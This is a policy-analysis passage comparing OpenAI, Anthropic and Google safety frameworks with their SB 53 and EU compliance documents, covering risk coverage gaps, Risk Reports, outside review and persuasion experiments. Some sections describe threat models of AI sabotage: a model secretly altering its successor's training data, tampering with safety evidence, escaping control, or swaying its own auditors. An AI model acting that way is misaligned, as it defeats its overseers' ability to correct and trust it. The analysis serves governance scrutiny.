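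None of this proves that OpenAI rewrote its promises to escape liability. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose fines in August 2026, which explains the timing of a new document in May at least as well as the February dispute does. For the EU, the public text is only a summary, so the full version may be more specific. In California, the public text is the framework, so that defense doesn't apply. The legal document also names more risks than the voluntary one and sets a much lower bar for harm. A company that only wanted to limit its liability would have avoided both if it could. The most likely explanation is that the laws determined which risks OpenAI had to list, and that caution about liability influenced how much it promised to do about each.

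Narrow wording gives only partial protection, as the November lawsuit shows. The state based its case on OpenAI's conduct and public assurances, which don't depend on how the company worded its framework. Narrow wording protects most against claims like the Midas Project's, which depend only on whether a company did what its document promised. OpenAI must complete its first yearly review of the Frontier Governance Framework by about January 2027. It could respond to the September complaint then by publishing its loss-of-control assessments or by removing its promise to publish them.

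## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy and the document written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for California's SB 53, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic loosened its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, left out the company's best-known promise, which was not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Four smaller revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

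Anthropic said in December that the compliance framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where that differed from the law. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". By that description, a risk missing from the policy is one that Anthropic either doesn't consider catastrophic or ranks below the risks it includes.

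### The end of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in graded sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching set in place or stop.

GovAI points out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

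Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest, and its main item is to keep the existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters to block help with biological weapons and controls on access to model weights. The second list contains the harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals did not match them, but it now begins from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

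A conditional form of the pause remains in an appendix. It covers "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic is about to build one and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one that most worries Anthropic. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which does not commit it to pausing.

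Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company will publicly grade itself against them. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". According to its log of changes, by April 2026 it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

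The second publication, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe how each threat could lead to harm, what its tests found, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A report covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body at Anthropic, must approve it too.

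### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company stops while the others continue, it says, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project.

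Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason for it. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a ruinous halt. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. But it conceded that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

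Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the rewrite confirms voluntary rules cannot hold. Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard voluntary safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns.

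GovAI's analysts first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later came to favor it on balance. They thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports. They still worried that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report, this would cause much less alarm than a halt in development, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the transparency.

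The argument from competition justifies dropping an unconditional pause, if one accepts that a careful company in the lead is worth having, but it explains less well why the list of unconditional promises is so short. GovAI suggests a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither would have weakened Anthropic's position against its rivals much.

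GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done some of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic.

### Which risks each document covers

The compliance framework describes how Anthropic assesses and mitigates four groups of risks, and sorts models into tiers for them: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and objects that it attaches no binding mitigations to the tiers, which is also the main weakness of OpenAI's legal document. The table's entries for the compliance framework follow Anthropic's summary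 of it.

| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4: trigger | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4: commitment | Compliance framework: trigger | Compliance framework: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training. New weapons: a substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For new weapons, the same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | Tiers | Assessment and mitigation |
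| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named | None | Tiers | Assessment and mitigation |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | None | Tiers | Assessment and mitigation |
| Sabotage and loss of control | A heavily used model with sensitive access that could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Tiers | Assessment and mitigation |
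| Automated AI research | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and Risk Reports with outside review | Not named | None |

If a commitment to an assessment or a safeguard counts as coverage, the voluntary policy covers three of these five risks and the compliance framework covers four. Two risks are in both, which leaves three orphans. Automated AI research is missing from the compliance framework, while cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons are missing from the policy. If all the weapons were merged into one category, as in SB 53, only automated AI research and cyberattacks would be orphans.

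The February 2026 rewrite of the policy, version 3.0, created most of this gap. The policy's weapons thresholds had included nuclear and radiological weapons, and GovAI notes that cyber operations, though never a formal category, were under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed both without explanation, which made them orphan risks because the compliance framework already named them. It also narrowed one gap by making sabotage its own category. Previously, the policy had covered sabotage only through its rules on automated research.

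Anthropic's policy probably omits nuclear risks because it defines catastrophe more narrowly than SB 53 does. Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its bar for new biological weapons is consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A radiological bomb that killed 200 people would fall far below that bar but well above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. GovAI, too, suspects that Anthropic no longer expected the omitted risks to reach catastrophic scale.

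This explanation is less convincing for cyberattacks. In its June 2026 proposal for regulation, Anthropic listed large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities among four categories of catastrophic risk, citing its own Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic also treats cyber as a catastrophic risk in its assessments for California. Yet version 3.4 of the policy, which covers the company's own priorities and came out the month after the proposal, still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may handle the risk well by other means, since the policy refers to a separate usage policy for dangers outside its scope.

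It is unclear whether Anthropic revised the compliance framework after the rewrite. By Gallagher's account, the framework contained no pause to remove, because it had never tied any safeguard to a tier. Gallagher suspects that Anthropic had two documents so that it could keep its detailed promises voluntary and make only vague ones in the binding document.

If Anthropic had submitted the old policy as its SB 53 framework, the pledge would have been enforceable in California, but only slightly harder to drop. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. The episode is still awkward for the company, which in December praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later it abandoned its central commitment,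 openly and with competition as the main reason, and the law did not apply because the commitment was in the old policy rather than the SB 53 framework.

### Sabotage, misalignment and loss of control

Anthropic has used several names for the danger that its own models might work against it. GovAI records the category in version 3.0 as "high-stakes sabotage". In version 3.4 it is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and in the compliance framework it is "AI sabotage and loss of control". Comparing only the headings would suggest an orphan risk in each document, even though the names mostly refer to the same risk.

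The overlap is incomplete, however. The policy is about a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that has some ability to act independently and conceal what it does. The fear is that such a model could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

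Suppose a model secretly altered its successor's training data. Nobody would be hurt that day, so the act would fall short of SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage, but the policy describes exactly this kind of act. If a model instead escaped its developer's control and wrecked a payment network at a cost of $3 billion, SB 53 would cover it, but the policy might not if the odds of a global catastrophe stayed the same. Anthropic's legal document appears to cover both cases, because it names both sabotage and loss of control. SB 53 gives Anthropic a reason to include both, since the law's questions about internal models extend to evading oversight.

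The commitment in the voluntary policy is weak for such a serious threat. Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit such sabotage, and it expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. Under the previous version of the policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold for automated research, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic did more than its rules required in February 2026, when it published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 without having declared that threshold crossed.

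### Automated AI research

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. From March 2025 it had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only a form of the higher level, just as the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower one.

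A model now crosses the threshold if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also does so if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that points to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled only if a single year brings that much. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since research also depends on other inputs.

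Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 to 3, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be crossed because the observed rate had not risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is no evidence of that. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but under this definition Anthropic could come to depend on AI for most of its research without triggering the policy's strictest rules, and that dependence itself makes oversight harder. The policy acknowledges that AI might then produce much of the evidence used to judge whether AI is safe.

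None of this has an equivalent among the risks Anthropic listed for the compliance framework. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 doesn't list automated research either. But the same June proposal from Anthropic that included cyber also named AI that automates its own development as a catastrophic risk for governments to regulate.

### The Risk Reports and METR's access

Anthropic published its second Risk Report of 2026 on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another disclosure, that the filters against help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April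 2026. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so this was not necessarily a breach, but it affected the only safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain unconditionally. The report at least made the failure public, which a list of thresholds could not have done.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. In practice, Anthropic has gone further. METR reviewed the automated-research section of the February report, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received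 company equipment and workspace.

METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) says that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, describes what sounds like a broader power: the right to redact any non-public information. The two accounts are consistent only if the categories cover nearly all non-public information.

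Anthropic used this right extensively. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what evidence is missing but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

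*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report under earlier terms that looked worse on paper, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they had far less secret material to disclose. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but it also gives them more evidence that the company will want to withhold.

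The access has already led to a disagreement about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. When the definition of a risk is this contested, an outside opinion on whether a model has reached a threshold is more useful than another revision of the wording.

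METR's published reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports cover automated research and misalignment. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviews the biological section. The consulting firm Accenture is to test models and their safeguards more generally, under a partnership that Anthropic announced in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Automated research has therefore received some of the closest outside scrutiny, although the compliance framework does not list it as a risk. None of the three organisations has a role specific to cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, the two risks that Anthropic names in the compliance framework but leaves out of its own policy. Anthropic says that evaluators working inside a company can also verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Those could include the commitments in the compliance framework, but METR's reviews so far have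 examined the Risk Reports, which only the voluntary policy requires.

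## Harmful manipulation: covered by some documents and left out of others

Neither of the two Anthropic documents compared above lists harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own policy in April 2025, then named manipulation in its legal document in May 2026. Between those dates, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for manipulation. All three companies have signed the EU Code, which obliges them to assess the risk.

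### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded a model's risk in each category from "low" to "critical", so it had to judge how persuasive each new model was.

The second version has no such category. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI listed five conditions for tracking a capability and wrote that it would handle persuasion elsewhere. It did not say which condition persuasion failed. The most likely are novelty, because governments and campaigns ran influence operations long before 2021, and speed, because a shift in public opinion is not instantaneous and may be reversible. Persuasion may also have failed on severity, because OpenAI requires the harm to be very severe. It probably did not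 fail on measurability, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation.

OpenAI named three substitutes: the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations into misuse, which include finding and disrupting influence operations. All three concern how the model or the customer behaves. Unlike the old category, none of them commits OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before release.

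Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, and something other companies' frameworks lacked. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category.

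That last point is hard to answer, because OpenAI reserves the research categories for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its conditions for tracking. Persuasion fits that description about as well as long-range autonomy does, and OpenAI admitted in 2026 that it had no robust tests for autonomy. Leaving out persuasion would make sense if OpenAI believed persuasion could never cause severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't argue that in the announcement.

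### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in the third version of the framework. The current version, 3.1 (Google, 2026), dates from 17 April 2026 and still labels the threshold "exploratory".

A model reaches Google's threshold for harmful manipulation if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings where Google has judged the stakes to be high. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A chatbot that often changes people's minds about a minor tax would therefore not qualify.

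Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google representative, asked what the company was doing about harmful manipulation, mentioned a new suite of evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described the method the following March. Researchers first record each participant's views on a subject, then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model steered explicitly, or a model steered less directly. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their beliefs, survey them and debrief them. The laboratory reports both efficacy, which is whether the model succeeds in changing people, and propensity, which is how readily it turns to manipulation. The distinction is useful because a model that manipulates without being told to needs different training, whereas one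 that does so only on request also calls for controls on its users.

Under Google's framework, when a model reaches an alert level set below the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the threshold and draw up a response. If the model reaches the threshold, Google may release it only after an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk, based on a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough). Google also recommends protecting the model's weights at "Security level 2+", which builds on a standard from the research organization RAND by adding defenses against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends the same level for CBRN and cyber, but explains that manipulation does not justify costlier security because the harm unfolds more slowly and society can defend itself.

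Google's framework has three gaps in how it covers manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and Google set them for CBRN and for misalignment but not for manipulation. Google also treats manipulation only as misuse by people, so a model that manipulated its own overseers would fall under the separate rules on misalignment, which concern stealth and awareness of its surroundings more than persuasion. Finally, when Google judges the remaining risk, it may take into account that other companies' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. Several companies' models are already highly persuasive, so Google could use that argument from the start.

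### Who owes an assessment

SB 53 barely covers manipulation. An influence operation that swung an election would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, because it need not cause deaths or property loss, and because persuading voters is not among the listed ways a model can cause harm. Manipulation could still qualify as a means to something on the list, such as theft, including by false pretense, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Such a model would meet the definition if it deceived its victims into handing over more than $1 billion in a single incident. A model that escaped its developer's control by deceiving an employee might also meet it, if enough harm followed.

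Under the EU Code, by contrast, manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a company estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process until it is.

OpenAI signed the Code, so it must give the EU an assessment of manipulation risk that its Preparedness Framework does not require. Its Frontier Governance Framework names manipulation as a risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI's list of the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates includes CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control, and omits manipulation. Judging by this public summary, OpenAI was not yet doing what the Code requires for manipulation, though the full version may contain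 more.

OpenAI's caveat on the subject also closely resembles one that Google published six weeks earlier. Both companies call their approach exploratory and warn that it "may be substantially changed over time". Google's warning applies to a threshold, while OpenAI's applies to a "risk tier" that its own document never defines.

The same document is also OpenAI's SB 53 framework, so California could try to enforce a promise it makes about manipulation, even though the law's definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes manipulation. But OpenAI has promised so little on this risk that there would be hardly anything to enforce.

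Anthropic also signed the whole Code, so it must give the EU an assessment of manipulation. Neither its voluntary policy nor its compliance framework lists manipulation, so a comparison of the two would show no orphan risk, and any assessment would have to appear in another document.

In fairness to the companies, the regulator has not settled what counts as a good assessment. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, a taskforce of signatories convened by the European Commission was still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios.

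xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Meta have taken different positions on the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories shows that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That is the chapter with the four risks, so xAI owes the same assessment of manipulation as OpenAI and Google, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. The Act still applies to Meta, as Euronews (2025) noted, but it has a general definition of systemic risk, broad enough to include manipulation, instead of the Code's list of four risks. A signatory has to assess the risk of manipulation before it can conclude that the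 risk is small, whereas Meta can more easily argue from the start that its models pose no such risk.

### What the experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the most thorough test of whether models can out-argue people. It includes four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The results below are shifts relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

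The humans were elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
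|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI only in the coaching experiment, where the AI did slightly better than average. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

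Speed and volume seem to explain most of the lead. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

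The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months for either human or AI persuaders.

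All of the participants had agreed to have a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

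Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary use, but the experiment covered only one policy and a chatbot that waited for the topic to come up. An operator less worried about discovery could have the chatbot raise the topic itself. If a chatbot had 20 million users and half of them opposed a policy, a 1-point shift in that half would be 100,000 people. That could matter in a close referendum if the effect carried over to voting and lasted until polling day, but the experiment doesn't show either.

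The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found a large effect when the model openly argued its case in conversation, but they differ on how often such conversations happen outside a study. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy once you have their attention, which is hard to get. He cites cost figures that fit this view. When the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs an estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is less than the $100 for traditional campaign methods, but not drastically less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as powerful in practice as in experiments, their effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. That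 lack of evidence is a weaker argument here than it would be for most technologies, because a successful covert campaign goes unnoticed.

If attention is the main limit on AI persuasion, the companies that already have it deserve the closest scrutiny. Meta owns some of the world's largest social platforms, and users of X summon Grok into public political arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Meta, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Grok was the least persuasive. The most persuasive were the Claude models from Anthropic, the company that leaves manipulation out of both of its documents. As a group, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

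### Whether manipulation is a severe risk

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly measured persuasion, and a model that wins an argument with accurate facts may leave people better informed. But they also found that false claims work about as well as true ones, so a model can easily move from persuasion to manipulation.

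*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models that were allowed to lie argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a model had misled them than after one had debunked the theory. However, instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to take part.

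That refusal is good evidence for OpenAI's approach of controlling what its models do instead of tracking how persuasive they are. It gives less support to the company's view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, because Costello and colleagues found the difference between models by running a test that a company could also run before a release.

Whether manipulation counts as severe depends on the definition. Nothing in these experiments suggests thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI can defend leaving persuasion off its list of tracked categories, but not off its research list. The immediate effects in Hackenburg's experiments arguably meet part of Google's definition, a systematic and substantial change in beliefs, since the AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policy issues. But a paid survey is not a high-stakes context,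 and no one has shown harm on a severe scale. If persuasive models are doing harm now, it is more likely to be significant than severe, and Google has set no level for significant harm. The EU's definition fits this sort of harm best because it has no minimum figure and includes effects on society as a whole. The evidence is strong enough to justify the assessment that the Code requires.

That the effects fade is more reassuring about elections than about decisions people make once. A fraud victim who regrets a bank transfer a week later has still lost the money. The Code also covers attempts to influence people who make high-stakes decisions, where the limits that Simon and Velez and colleagues rely on are weakest. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the case of a model with aims of its own that sways the people who audit it. They already read what the model writes, so it wouldn't need to win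 their attention, and it would have to persuade them only until they approved its release. Neither of the two main studies tested anything like this.

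## Harms that neither kind of document covers

Comparing two documents reveals the risks that only one of them covers, but not those that both omit. To find those, a reader needs a list that someone else wrote. The invented company described earlier covered eight risks across its two frameworks, five of them orphans. If an outside list named those eight and four more, the count of orphans would still be five, however serious the other four were.

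The voluntary policies shaped SB 53, which shaped the compliance frameworks, so a harm that the early policies left out was likely to be missing from the later documents too. For the same reason, a list taken from SB 53 or from the EU Code's four risks would repeat most of the omissions.

### Surveillance and intimate imagery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks, and that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery "receive less emphasis" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

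The report's own comparison of twelve companies' frameworks supports stronger wording. Eleven of the twelve list biological weapons or CBRN weapons in general, and eleven list cyberattacks or malware. None names surveillance or intimate images of adults. Cohere's comes closest, giving child sexual exploitation as an example of malicious use. Some of the versions compared are now out of date, but OpenAI's two frameworks, Anthropic's two, and Google's current one still list neither harm.

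Generating intimate images of people without their consent is already a common harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said this had happened to them. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims. Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on frequency and severity are scarce, partly because victims are often reluctant to come forward. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates.

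The report's 2026 edition has much less on surveillance, with no section on the subject. It deals with risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops privacy and bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

Better examples come from the reports Anthropic publishes on the misuse it detects. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, including a domestic surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali, a country of about 25 million people, and guidance and control software for conventional weapons in Yemen. Neither use is among the risks that Anthropic's two frameworks list.

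OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability help explain why harms like these stay off the lists. Intimate imagery would meet some of them. The capability is measurable, because testers can ask a model for such images and count the refusals, and the harm is hard to undo, because nobody can reliably recall an image once it has spread. But it would fail on novelty, because people were making deepfake pornography well before 2021, and on severity, because it causes far fewer deaths and less economic damage than OpenAI's definition requires. Mass surveillance would probably fail on the same two conditions. On severity, for example, a system that tracked every phone in a country might cause no deaths and little economic damage.

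### Checking the frameworks against outside lists

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) checked OpenAI's safety framework against the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository collects more than 1,600 risks from research papers and reports and sorts them into 24 categories. For each category, they rated how strongly the framework directs OpenAI to evaluate the risk. Their scale runs from allowing an action to requiring it, and comes from affordance theory, which studies what an object lets or leads people to do.

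The researchers found that OpenAI's framework does not demand evaluation in any of the 24 risk categories. It requests some evaluation in three: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. Governance failure is included because OpenAI tests whether AI could speed up research beyond what the company's oversight can handle. The framework requests research in three more categories, including AI that pursues its own goals. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, including "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

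OpenAI has not replaced that version of the framework, so the count still describes its safety policy. Adding the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 would change the results slightly. Its coverage of loss of control would move AI with its own goals up the scale, and it at least names manipulation, but surveillance would stay at the same level.

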